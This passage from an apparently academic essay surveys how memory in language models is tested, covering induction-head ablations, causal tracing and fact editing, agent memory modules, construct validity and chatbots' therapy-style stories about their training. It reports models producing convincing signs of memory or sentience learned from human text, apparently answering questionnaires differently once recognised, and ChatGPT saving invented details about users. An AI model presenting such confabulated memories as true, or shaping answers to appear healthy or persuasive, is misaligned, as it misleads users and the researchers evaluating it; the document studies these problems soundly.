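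Weight editing tests whether a lasting change to weights in a particular place alters what the model recalls. A patch affects only the current run, whereas a weight edit carries over into every later conversation. Salehjahromi and colleagues advise against calling every such intervention "editing", because temporary control over an answer differs from a lasting change in what the system holds.

### Induction heads

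An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and favours what followed it. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, illustrate this with the list G R D B T H M B, in which each letter is one token. The usual account of what happens has three steps:

1. When the model processes T, an earlier layer leaves information at T's position that the previous token was B.
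2. At the second B, the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to T.
3. The head brings T's identity forward, and the model gives T a higher probability of coming next.

The order of the list is random, so grammar and general knowledge are no help in predicting T.

People show a related pattern called the contiguity effect. When they recall a list in any order they like, they tend to follow one item with a nearby item from the list, more often a later neighbour than an earlier one. Psychologists measure this by lag, the distance between the two items on the list. In the example, T is at lag +1 from the first B, and D is at lag −1.

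Mistry and colleagues trained two small models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They gave each model a random list of 500 common tokens followed by a repeat of one from the middle, and recorded the probability it assigned to each listed token as the next one. After about 1,000 steps of training, the probability of the token at lag +1 had risen roughly tenfold. The researchers then disabled the heads with the highest induction scores, which measure how much of a head's attention goes to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Disabling these heads, about 5% of the total, eliminated the contiguity effect.

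Disabling an equal number of other heads in the same layers had much less effect, especially in the models trained on the two larger datasets. Matching the layers is useful because damage to an early layer can disrupt everything after it.

In April 2026, members of the same group published a follow-up with larger models, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues). They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9b, each in a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions. Five of the eight versions clearly favoured the token at lag +1. The base version of Mistral tended to repeat the cue itself, and neither version of Llama had much preference.

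The probabilities were low throughout, since almost any word can continue a random list. The instruction-trained Mistral gave the token at lag +1 a probability of 4.3% with one induction head disabled and 1.4% with 100 disabled. When the researchers disabled 100 random heads instead, the probability was 6.9%. They suggest that some of the other heads normally reduce this kind of copying.

Base Gemma was an exception. Disabling 100 induction heads cut its figure from 7.1% to 0.2%, but disabling 100 random heads also cut it to 0.5%. The difference was clear with only 50 heads disabled, when the figure was 0.3% for induction heads and 3.7% for random ones. Disabling enough components can destroy an ability regardless of what those components do, so it helps to remove them gradually.

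Bajaj and colleagues also tested whether the models could recall items in order. The prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy except the last, which the model had to copy. Only Llama and Qwen learned the task reliably. In the instruction-trained Llama, the probability of moving correctly from one letter to the next fell from 0.98 to 0.28 with 50 induction heads disabled, but only to 0.90 with 50 random heads disabled. For the equivalent Qwen model, the probabilities were 0.00 with induction heads disabled and 1.00 with random heads disabled. But when 25 heads were disabled in the base version of Llama, it did slightly worse without random heads (0.46) than without induction heads (0.54).

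The researchers chose the random heads from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores but did not match them by layer, so this control is weaker than the one in the 2025 study. Blocking a head's attention completely had a larger effect than making the head attend evenly to the whole text. Disabling induction heads in only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than disabling the same number throughout the model, which suggests that ordered recall depends on many heads spread across the layers.

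### Is this episodic memory?

The case for calling it episodic memory rests on the contiguity effect. Many psychologists think the effect arises because recalling an item also brings back some of the context in which the person encountered it. Brain recordings support this to some extent, because activity during recall partly returns to its state during the original event. Bajaj and colleagues also cite evidence that people with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobe have trouble recovering this context.

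The human effect covers neighbours in both directions and over a wide range of time scales. In the models that Mistry and colleagues trained, however, attention to neighbouring tokens mostly faded within two to four positions, and in the larger models the preference was concentrated at lag +1. Mistry and colleagues warn against direct parallels with human memory, partly because people in such experiments receive instructions. The follow-up describes the pattern as specific to transformers, and its title does not mention "episodic memory".

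The list meets the five conditions for memory-like organisation. Reading it is the earlier event, and the text persists in the context window. The model keeps T distinct from the other letters, a single B is enough to retrieve it, and the ablations show that the model uses this information. The retained state consists of the text and the activations computed from it, and the induction heads retrieve from that state. Salehjahromi and colleagues similarly reject the label "artificial hippocampus" for a component that only takes part in retrieval.

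Clayton and Dickinson's jays combined what they had hidden with where and how long ago they had hidden it. An induction head uses only what followed what, so "ordered copying from context" is a better description of what it does. A list in which B appears twice would show the difference. Suppose T follows B in a part headed "morning", K follows B in a part headed "evening", and the tester asks what came after B in the evening. A head that matched B alone would favour T and K equally. A whole model would probably answer correctly, but then some other component must have used the heading, and the researcher would have to find that component before crediting the induction heads.

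### Tracing and editing facts

Induction heads retrieve material from the context window, whereas facts learned in training are held in the weights. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to locate these facts using a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They ran a prompt about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, then ran it again with the input for the subject's name scrambled so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations piece by piece and measured how far the answer recovered. It recovered most when they restored feed-forward activations in the middle layers as the model processed the subject's name, or attention activations near the final output.

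Meng and colleagues then edited facts by treating a feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. In this picture, a table of weights *W* turns a key *k*, the pattern for "Eiffel Tower", into a value *Wk*, from which later layers get "Paris". To make the model answer "Rome", the researcher needs the same key to produce a different value, *v*\*. The simplest edit that does this is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

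Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*\*. For another key *q*, the output changes by (*v*\* − *Wk*) × (*k*ᵀ*q* / *k*ᵀ*k*), which is zero only if *q* doesn't overlap with *k*. Editing a fact about the Eiffel Tower may therefore change the model's output about other subjects with similar keys. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, uses a refined version of the formula that limits this effect. A later method, MEMIT, inserts many facts at once across several layers.

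The edits worked, which shows that changing a layer can control the model's answer, but the original fact may be stored somewhere else. Peter Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layer picked out by causal tracing was a poor guide to the best layer to edit. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information in another, much as a correction slip on page 20 of a book can override a mistake on page 12.

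Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of the early and middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name. They note that ROME works better on average when it targets that token than others.

Tracing seems able to identify a broad region but not a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three wordings. Tracing pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for the third. If the fact were in one layer, the wording should make little difference.

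By contrast, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. It measured directly where edits worked best and found the same general region that tracing had indicated, the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. The editing method *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to choose where to edit, but selects six consecutive layers and treats their weights as shared by many facts.

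Most of this research concerns simple facts with a subject, a relation and an object, because they are easy to change and score. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that it is still unclear whether other kinds of learning are localised in the same way.

### Judging an intervention

A model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may have acquired a new fact or only a new reply to one prompt. Salehjahromi and colleagues propose that researchers judge changes to memory in both brains and models by asking whether they are selective, general, persistent and reversible, and report each result separately. If the edit is general, it will also change the model's answer to "Which city should I visit to climb the Eiffel Tower?" If it is selective, the model will still place the Louvre in Paris. A persistent edit would still work in a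 new conversation. To test whether the edit is reversible, the researcher could subtract what she added to the weights and check whether the model answers "Paris" again.

Selectivity is hard to define because some related answers ought to change. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, should also change the nearest big river to the Tiber. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists tests of such knock-on effects. It also cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which edits that worked on the original prompt often worked less well with natural questions, free-form answers or a long series of further edits. An edit that fails in these ways is poor evidence of a lasting change in the model's knowledge.

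Salehjahromi and colleagues also suggest looking for traces of the old answer. If a probe can still read "Paris" from an early layer of the edited model, the edit may have overridden the fact without erasing it. That would support Hase and colleagues' explanation of why editing and tracing can point to different layers.

Neuroscientists have less control over what they change. In mice, they can label neurons that were active during learning and later silence or reactivate them, but stimulation in people usually affects much broader circuits. According to Salehjahromi and colleagues, nobody can yet delete one memory from a brain or a language model without affecting related knowledge. They add that if changing one part of the system has a strong effect, that part may be an important step in a distributed process without storing the fact itself.

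### When removing a part changes nothing

Removing a component that a system uses may have no effect because a backup takes over, as Martin and Deutscher's account of causes allows. Suppose an agent keeps the same facts in two stores and scores 80 on a test. Removing either store alone lowers its score to 78, but removing both lowers it to 20. Removing the stores one at a time would suggest that neither matters much. The 60-point loss from removing both is far greater than the two separate losses combined, which total 4 points, and this shows that each store compensates for the loss of the other.

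Something similar may have happened in *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that creates a "digital twin" of a user, a chatbot meant to talk as that person would. Its working memory holds up to 20 recent turns of conversation, its episodic memory summaries of events, and its semantic memory more general conclusions about the user. The researchers tested it on 300 questions from LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about them, where a perfect score is 1.

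| Model | All memory | No semantic | No episodic | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.628 | 0.625 | 0.630 | 0.417 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 0.641 | 0.631 | 0.618 | 0.429 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.563 | 0.545 | 0.532 | 0.381 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.318 | 0.302 | 0.294 | 0.216 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.296 | 0.271 | 0.265 | 0.193 |

With GPT-5.4, removing either the semantic or the episodic part made almost no difference, but removing all memory cut the score by a third. The two parts probably contain much of the same information. However, Lin and colleagues do not report a version that removes both parts but keeps working memory, so the loss of recent turns might explain some of the drop. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.417 without any record of the conversation (last column), so a good part of its normal score could come from plausible guessing.

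### What a memory module does

Agents like the one in *RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) have a memory store, but it is less obvious what each part contributes. This agent first saves every exchange with the user word for word in what is called subconscious memory. When a new exchange resembles enough earlier ones (five, in the test described here), a language model summarises them for the episodic memory. It then rereads the exchanges and saves to the semantic memory any facts that the summary left out. To answer a question, the agent retrieves records from all three memories.

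With GPT-4.1-mini, the complete system scored 81.10 out of 100 on LoCoMo. It scored 79.94 without the episodic memory and 70.58 without the semantic memory. Removing the word-for-word record lowered the score most, to 51.88, because exchanges that never recurred were stored only there.

Answering without the episodic memory lowered the agent's score only slightly, even though LoCoMo's questions are about conversations between particular people. Dai and colleagues attribute the small loss to overlap, because the semantic memory recovers details that the summaries omit and can partly replace them. When the researchers also had the agent extract facts without first comparing the exchanges with a summary, its score fell from 79.94 to 74.22. The summaries therefore helped the agent decide what to save. Removing them only when the agent answered questions would not have revealed this effect.

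Entries in RecMem's episodic memory also generally don't correspond to single episodes, because the agent creates an entry only when a topic keeps coming up and may later merge further exchanges into it. If a user mentions an allergy once, the episodic memory will have no entry about it, but the subconscious memory will hold the message with its date. The subconscious memory therefore best fits the psychological meaning of "episodic".

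Other designers use the word "episodic" for different things. In *Episodic-Semantic Memory Architecture for Long-Horizon Scientific Agents* (Milosevic, 2026), the episodic buffer is the last ten messages, which would belong to working memory in Lin and colleagues' system. Milosevic's "neocortical memory", named after the outer layer of the brain, is a written summary of the user's research. A claim that an agent "has episodic memory" is therefore hard to assess without knowing what the module saves, when it saves it, and how removing the module changes the agent's answers.

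### What ChatGPT saves about its users

The records in a store can also differ from what happened. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users, who had requested their records under European data protection law and donated them. The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember" or "save" and found an explicit request in only 4% of cases, so ChatGPT apparently saved the other 96% without a direct request. About half of the memories described a user's mental states, most often wishes or goals.

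Dash and colleagues state in their abstract that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what the user said. That figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appeared in the user's recorded history, which included earlier memories. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%. Word overlap tends to overstate grounding, because a long history contains most common words and a wrong guess saved earlier can make a new memory look well supported.

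A more informative test used GPT-4o to judge whether each memory followed from the history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with nearly 94% of them. Some memories were rated too low because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o didn't have. The results still suggest that most memories reflect what users said and a substantial minority are inferences.

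One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been buying a present for someone else. Another user asked ChatGPT to give a person a more interesting occupation, and ChatGPT saved a memory that the person was now a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user's message didn't mention this job, so ChatGPT had probably invented it in its reply and then saved it.

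ChatGPT lets users delete saved memories, so they can carry out a simple ablation. The user who asked about Nirvana could request music recommendations in several new conversations, delete the entry, make the same requests again, and then restore it. If grunge bands became less common after the deletion and returned after the restoration, the entry was affecting the recommendations. If nothing changed, another entry might be supplying the same information. A clear effect would not show that the entry is accurate. If ChatGPT used it to write "You told me that you like Nirvana", that statement would be false even though it drew on a real state retained from a real conversation.

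## How separate lines of evidence combine

A chatbot with a default Hangman word, such as "planet", could name the same word each time the player regenerated the reveal, pass the forked test, and pass it again with reworded questions. A tester might count these as three separate passes, even though the default word explains all of them.

The tester would learn more by comparing games with the same public text but different private notes, because a word the model gives by default doesn't change with the note. But the tester supplied the word in the note, and a model that can use such a word may never write one there itself. A forked game in which the model makes its own choice doesn't have this weakness. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests like these, which would fail for different reasons.

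### Converging operations and construct validity

The psychologists Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen called this strategy "converging operations" in 1956. The experimenter combines procedures to eliminate explanations that any one of them would leave open. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, give an example from Garner's earlier work, in which people divided up the distance between two stimuli. Their answers might have depended on that distance, or only on the other stimuli they were given for comparison. One method could not separate these explanations, but a combination of methods showed that the answers depended on the comparison stimuli.

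Proffitt and Bertenthal (1990), in *Converging operations revisited*, recommend the same strategy for studying what infants perceive, since infants can't describe it. Chatbots readily describe their memories, but a tester can't rely on those descriptions, so she faces much the same problem.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how psychologists can check a test when they have no accepted standard to compare it with. They used the term "construct" for the attribute such a test is supposed to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which the test's scores support claims about that attribute.

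In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation is 1 when two measures rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no such relationship.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or only how much a student wants academic success. Further results favour anxiety. The scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the student's thinking. The scores have almost no relation to social class, career aims or values, which Cronbach and Meehl say makes it fairly safe to reject academic ambition as the explanation.

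A test of a chatbot's recall needs low correlations too. In the council meeting example, if the chatbot and a copy without the minutes do well and badly on the same questions, the test is probably measuring how easy the details are to guess.

### A matrix for recall and fluency

Campbell and Fiske combined these requirements in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A trait is what the researcher wants to measure, and a method is how she measures it. Any score reflects both, so she needs at least two traits and two methods to tell their effects apart.

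Suppose a researcher gives the council minutes to 40 chatbots with different memory systems. Another language model rates each chatbot's written account of the meeting for accuracy and fluency. The chatbots also take two multiple-choice tests, one about the meeting and one in which they pick the best-written of four sentences. The table shows invented correlations across the 40 chatbots. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between two rounds of the same test.

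| | Recall, judge | Fluency, judge | Recall, multiple choice | Fluency, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, judge | (0.90) | | | |
| Fluency, judge | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
| Recall, multiple choice | 0.55 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Fluency, multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske first look for agreement between different measures of the same trait. The two recall scores correlate at 0.55 and the two fluency scores at 0.50, which is reasonable. These correlations should be higher than those between scores that share neither trait nor method, and they are, as the latter are only 0.20 and 0.15.

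They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured in the same way. The multiple-choice tests meet this requirement, with a correlation of 0.30, but the judge's ratings don't. Its accuracy ratings agree better with its own fluency ratings (0.70) than with the other test of recall, so it may be giving well-written accounts credit for accuracy. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and Campbell and Fiske mention an early case in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63. A researcher who had only the judge's ratings might have concluded that recall and fluency were nearly the same ability. (A fourth requirement, that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, needs at least three traits.)

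Campbell and Fiske applied this reasoning to test results that R. L. Thorndike had published in 1936. Two of the tests were supposed to involve memory, one for names and faces and the other for learning more abstract material. They correlated at 0.31, but each correlated about as well, at 0.29 to 0.35, with tests of comprehension and vocabulary that used the other kind of material. The correlations therefore provided no evidence that the two memory tests shared anything specific to memory.

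Methods also vary in how independent they are. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Regenerating a chatbot's reply mainly tests reliability, while comparing its answers before and after someone edits its private note comes closer to testing validity.

### Recent work on language-model tests

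Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which they compare language models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks. Only 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank the models similarly. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language-model judge and all others, the coefficient for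 format rose to 0.526, and a shared subject no longer predicted greater agreement.

BBQ, a widely used benchmark, is meant to measure social bias. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave an order closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. They caution that benchmarks of a broad concept such as bias may give conflicting results because they measure different parts of it.

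The models' general ability can also raise all the correlations. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that when researchers extract a few underlying abilities from many benchmark scores, those abilities are often proxies for model size. In the example with 40 chatbots, recall and fluency might correlate only because larger models do both better. An experiment that removes the minutes from one chatbot avoids this problem because the model's size stays the same.

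Two tests may look more independent than they are. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) gave models two personality questionnaires and treated strong correlations between them as evidence of convergent validity. But a model that had learned how an outgoing person fills in a questionnaire would give similar answers on both. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared questionnaire answers with ratings of the models' responses to other prompts, and found a gap between self-reports and behaviour. It relied mainly on human raters, because language-model judges may share biases with the models they rate.

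### A worked example with odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much several results should change someone's mind. Suppose that a researcher initially thinks there is a one in ten chance that a chatbot has memory-like organisation, which is odds of 1 to 9. She runs four tests. A chatbot with memory-like organisation passes each test six times in seven, and one without it passes twice in seven. All these numbers are invented. A pass is therefore three times likelier if the chatbot has memory-like organisation, and if it passes all four tests she multiplies the odds by three each time:

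(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 9

The odds are now 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. This calculation assumes that once we know whether a chatbot has memory-like organisation, its result on one test doesn't help us predict its result on another.

A default word would break this assumption. Suppose two of the tests are vulnerable to it, so that most chatbots without memory that pass one do so because of a default, and five in seven of them then pass the other. A chatbot with memory still passes six times in seven. The second of these passes is therefore only 6/5, or 1.2, times likelier under memory:

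(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 × 1.2 = 3.6

Odds of 3.6 to 1 are a probability of about 78%. If all four tests had exactly the same flaw, so that any chatbot that passed one would pass the rest, the last three would add no evidence, and the researcher's estimate would stay at the 25% she reached after the first pass.

Now suppose that the tests are independent again, but the chatbot passes three and fails the fourth. A chatbot with memory fails once in seven times and one without it fails five times in seven, so the failure counts five to one against memory:

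(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 × (1/5) = 0.6

This is 37.5%, half the 75% she had reached after three passes. A count of three passes out of four would not have shown how much the failure matters.

A failure is strong evidence against memory only if systems with memory rarely fail the test. GPT-OSS 120B failed nearly half its diagnosis games even with all its reasoning available, so a failure in that test should count as much weaker evidence.

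Nobody has measured ratios like these for a full set of memory tests, but researchers could estimate them. Shkolnikov's experiment, for example, had some runs with a planted choice and some without. A tester could apply several tests to systems with and without a planted choice and compare the pass rates. To see how much the tests overlap, she could also check how often systems without a planted choice passed both tests in a pair. The estimates would be reliable only if the planted choices resembled the kind of memory she wanted to detect.

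### The gaming problem

Many behavioural tests of language models share a weakness, which is that the models can learn from human writing what people find convincing. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described this problem in an essay for *Aeon*, which YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Toronto, also published. They were asking whether an AI system could be sentient, meaning capable of feeling. Researchers look for signs of sentience in animals, such as nursing a wound until it heals, and an octopus that does this hasn't learned from human writing what would convince them.

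A language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing about feelings, including discussions of what would persuade people that a machine had them. It can therefore produce the signs of sentience without being sentient. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem, and stress that it doesn't require an intention to deceive. They compare it to a robotic patient at Imperial College London, built to train doctors, that makes pained faces when it registers pressure. In their view, once a system can game a sign, the sign no longer provides evidence.

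*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes the same contrast with animals and traces the problem to the models' training objective. The argument also applies to memory. People often write about hesitating over a date, correcting a detail or recalling one thing because of another. A chatbot could learn all these habits from the same text, so finding several of them together would be little better evidence of memory-like organisation than finding one.

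*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) argues that imitating one sign of consciousness doesn't automatically produce a coherent set of them, and cites a later argument by Andrews that clusters of signs from independent sources keep some value as evidence. But the sources must also be independent of the training text. Human writing often describes whole clusters of signs, so a model could learn them together.

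Memory tests are harder to game than tests of sentience because the tester can know what happened. If she picks the council's meeting place at random, the chatbot can't have learned her choice from its training text. It may imitate the way people talk when they remember something, but it can't work out the place by doing so. Gaming is therefore a serious problem for tests that look for human-like errors or a sincere manner, but a much smaller one for tests of arbitrary details.

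### Why internal tests still need behaviour

Andrews and Birch conclude that tests of sentience should look for deep features of a system's design that the system can't game. A similar argument would favour probes and ablations as tests of memory. But a probe may be picking up the surface text, and ablating enough components at random can destroy an ability, as it did in base Gemma.

Internal tests also depend on behaviour for their interpretation. A researcher who trains a probe to read the secret word may label each game with the word the model later reveals, and she judges what an ablation has damaged by which answers change. Without the model's behaviour, she would know only that some numbers differed between games. The labels can also introduce a behavioural test's flaw into an internal one. If the revealed words are defaults, the probe may learn to read those, and its success will then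 agree with the forked test for the wrong reason.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, raises a more general doubt about internal evidence. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models, because research on their internal mechanisms has mostly explained narrow behaviours. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach, which defines an attribute by its relations to other attributes and to observations, and he calls this set of relations a nomological network.

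That may be the better approach to a broad ability such as reasoning. But a claim of memory-like organisation is causal by definition, because the retained state has to help produce the answer, so correlations alone can't establish it. The claim is also often narrow, for example that a model has retained "plant" and not "chess", which makes it better suited to the kind of internal research that Freiesleben says has succeeded.

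Internal tests might eventually become more trustworthy than the behaviour researchers first used to check them. Cronbach and Meehl describe how this happened with the thermometer. People first accepted mercury as a measure of heat because it expanded when things felt hotter. Mercury then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists developed a theory that explained why it expanded, so people now trust the thermometer more than touch.

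### What a pass or a failure shows

The table assumes that the tester has taken the precautions described for each method, such as a text-only baseline for a probe.

| Line of evidence | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double dissociation between recall and fluency | Recall and fluency differ only in difficulty | Where the information is, and whether one trade-off explains both scores | The test found no separation, perhaps because the scores had no room to change |
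| Held-out consistency | The model fitted its answers to one another | The model may have a default answer, unless the tester varies the secret behind identical public text | Nothing fixed the answers, or the model did not use its record properly |
| Probe | The activations contain no information about the item | The model may not use the information | This probe did not find the information in this place |
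| Ablation or patching | The altered part has no effect on the answer | The part may only read or pass on the information | The part has no effect in this test, or a backup took over |

Most of the failures are weaker evidence than the passes. Only inconsistent answers count directly against a retained choice. Failures are more informative when the tester knows the method can succeed. If a probe reads the secret word easily when the choice is in a private note but does no better than guessing when there is no note, the failure is reasonable evidence that the probed activations don't contain a choice.

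### How much evidence each claim needs

Of the claims about memory, retention needs the least evidence. One well-designed recall test is enough if the chatbot does much better than a copy that had no access to the material.

A claim of memory-like organisation needs evidence that the answers depend on the particular event, and that changing the retained state changes the answers. Comparing games with different secrets but the same public text provides the first, and patching or editing the retained state provides the second. A probe can help find the state, but it isn't essential. If the state is a saved note that the tester can edit, she doesn't need access to the activations either.

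To show that a system has a record of its own past, the tester also has to examine where the record came from. She could give a chatbot two logs, one of its own conversation with a user and one of another chatbot's, and ask which conversation it took part in. If it answers correctly, she could swap the labels on the logs and ask again. If the chatbot now picks the other conversation, it was relying on the label. Its first answer could still rest on a genuine record, but only if the software wrote the label because the conversation took place.

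### Is the standard too high?

Research on human and animal memory rarely provides all four lines of evidence. Clayton and Dickinson tested their jays' behaviour without recording from or damaging the birds' brains. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists test construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. It would be unfair to dismiss a chatbot's memory for lacking evidence that nobody requires for human memory.

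That objection is right that not every claim needs all four lines. Campbell and Fiske regarded agreement between two clearly different methods as a satisfactory minimum. But the same number of passed tests can justify more confidence about a person than about a chatbot, because we already have good reason to think that a healthy adult can remember a conversation. If the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour, a single pass that triples the odds raises them to 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96%, which is higher than the chatbot in the earlier example reached after four passes. The jays' behaviour is also easier to interpret because they can't have learned it from descriptions of birds remembering.

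Stricter tests are also easier to carry out on language models than on people. Anyone with an open model and enough computing power can copy a conversation partway through and ask each copy a different question, or put the model's internal activity from one run into another. Researchers can't do either with people. Outsiders have fewer options with a closed model.

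## Chatbots' accounts of their own training

Some of the most vivid stories that chatbots tell about their past come from closed models, so outsiders have few ways to check them. In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2026), Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. The chatbots described their training as a chaotic childhood and safety testing as a betrayal. The researchers first posted the paper in December 2025 and added a large set of experiments in a revision dated July 2026.

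Taken literally, a story like this implies that the system has a record of its own past. But a chatbot could also compose it from explanations of how companies train chatbots and accounts of unhappy childhoods, both of which are plentiful in its training data.

### The therapy sessions

The researchers told each chatbot that it was the client and they were the therapist. They took their questions from an online list for human therapists, covering early experiences, relationships, self-criticism and hopes for the future. They promised to keep the client "safe, supported and heard" and never suggested that training had been traumatic. The sessions ran over four weeks and, according to The Week's *Can AI feel distress?* (2026), had breaks of hours or days between them.

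Gemini gave the most dramatic answers. It compared pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once". It called the next stage, in which people's ratings of a model's replies guide further training, its "Strict Parents". It described red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as "gaslighting on an industrial scale". Grok wrote about a conflict between curiosity and constraint. ChatGPT was more guarded and talked more about its users. Claude mostly refused the role, said it had no feelings, and turned the conversation back to the user's wellbeing.

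One of Gemini's stories can be checked. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard made a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope in an advertisement, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion. Gemini 3.0 described this as "a specific memory" that had changed its personality. But Bard ran on a different model, and newspapers reported the mistake widely. Gemini could know about the mistake the way the woman in Sutton and Windhorst's example knew about her bee sting, although she was stung herself and Gemini did not make the mistake.

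The researchers also gave the chatbots more than a dozen psychological questionnaires. One was the GAD-7, which measures how often seven symptoms of anxiety have bothered a person. Scores run from 0 to 21. In people, scores of 5, 10 and 15 mark the start of mild, moderate and severe anxiety. The chatbots received the questions either one per message or all at once.

| Model and mode | GAD-7, item by item | GAD-7, whole form |
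|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, standard | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

ChatGPT in extended mode scored as moderately anxious, but showed no anxiety when it was given the whole form. Its score on a worry questionnaire fell from 80, the highest possible, to 16, the lowest. Khadangi and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a complete questionnaire and then gave healthy answers, while Gemini often recognised one and still reported symptoms. ChatGPT's training was the same in both formats, so its training history alone can't explain either score.

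The paper's prose doesn't always match its results. It reports moderate or severe anxiety for Gemini "in both Pro whole questionnaire conditions", but there was only one such condition, and the other high score came from Gemini Fast. In the later experiments, distress-related themes fell when the models restated their answers in more balanced terms, but the paper gives the fall as 28% in one place and 36.6% in another. Neither discrepancy changes the overall findings.

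### Role-play or a self-model?

Khadangi and colleagues accept that a model trained on therapy blogs and trauma memoirs should be able to write this kind of story. They originally gave four reasons for thinking that more was going on:

- Grok and Gemini kept returning to the same few events, even when the question had nothing to do with training.
- The worry and shame in their stories matched their questionnaire scores.
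- Each chatbot had a distinct profile, and Claude declined to take part.
- Changing the format or reasoning mode altered the scores but left the central story recognisable.

They proposed that the models had learned "internal self-models". According to TV Azteca's *¿Y si la IA también necesitara terapia?*, Khadangi similarly said that the consistent patterns point to a central model of the self derived from training.

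Andrey Kormilitzin, who studies the use of AI in health care at Oxford, disagreed. He told the journal *Nature* that the models had drawn on the many therapy transcripts in their training data and that their answers did not reveal hidden states, according to the Turkish news report *Araştırmaya göre bazı dil modelleri, kendi eğitim süreçlerini "travmatik" olarak niteleyebiliyor*. But he shared the researchers' concern that such answers could reinforce distress in vulnerable people.

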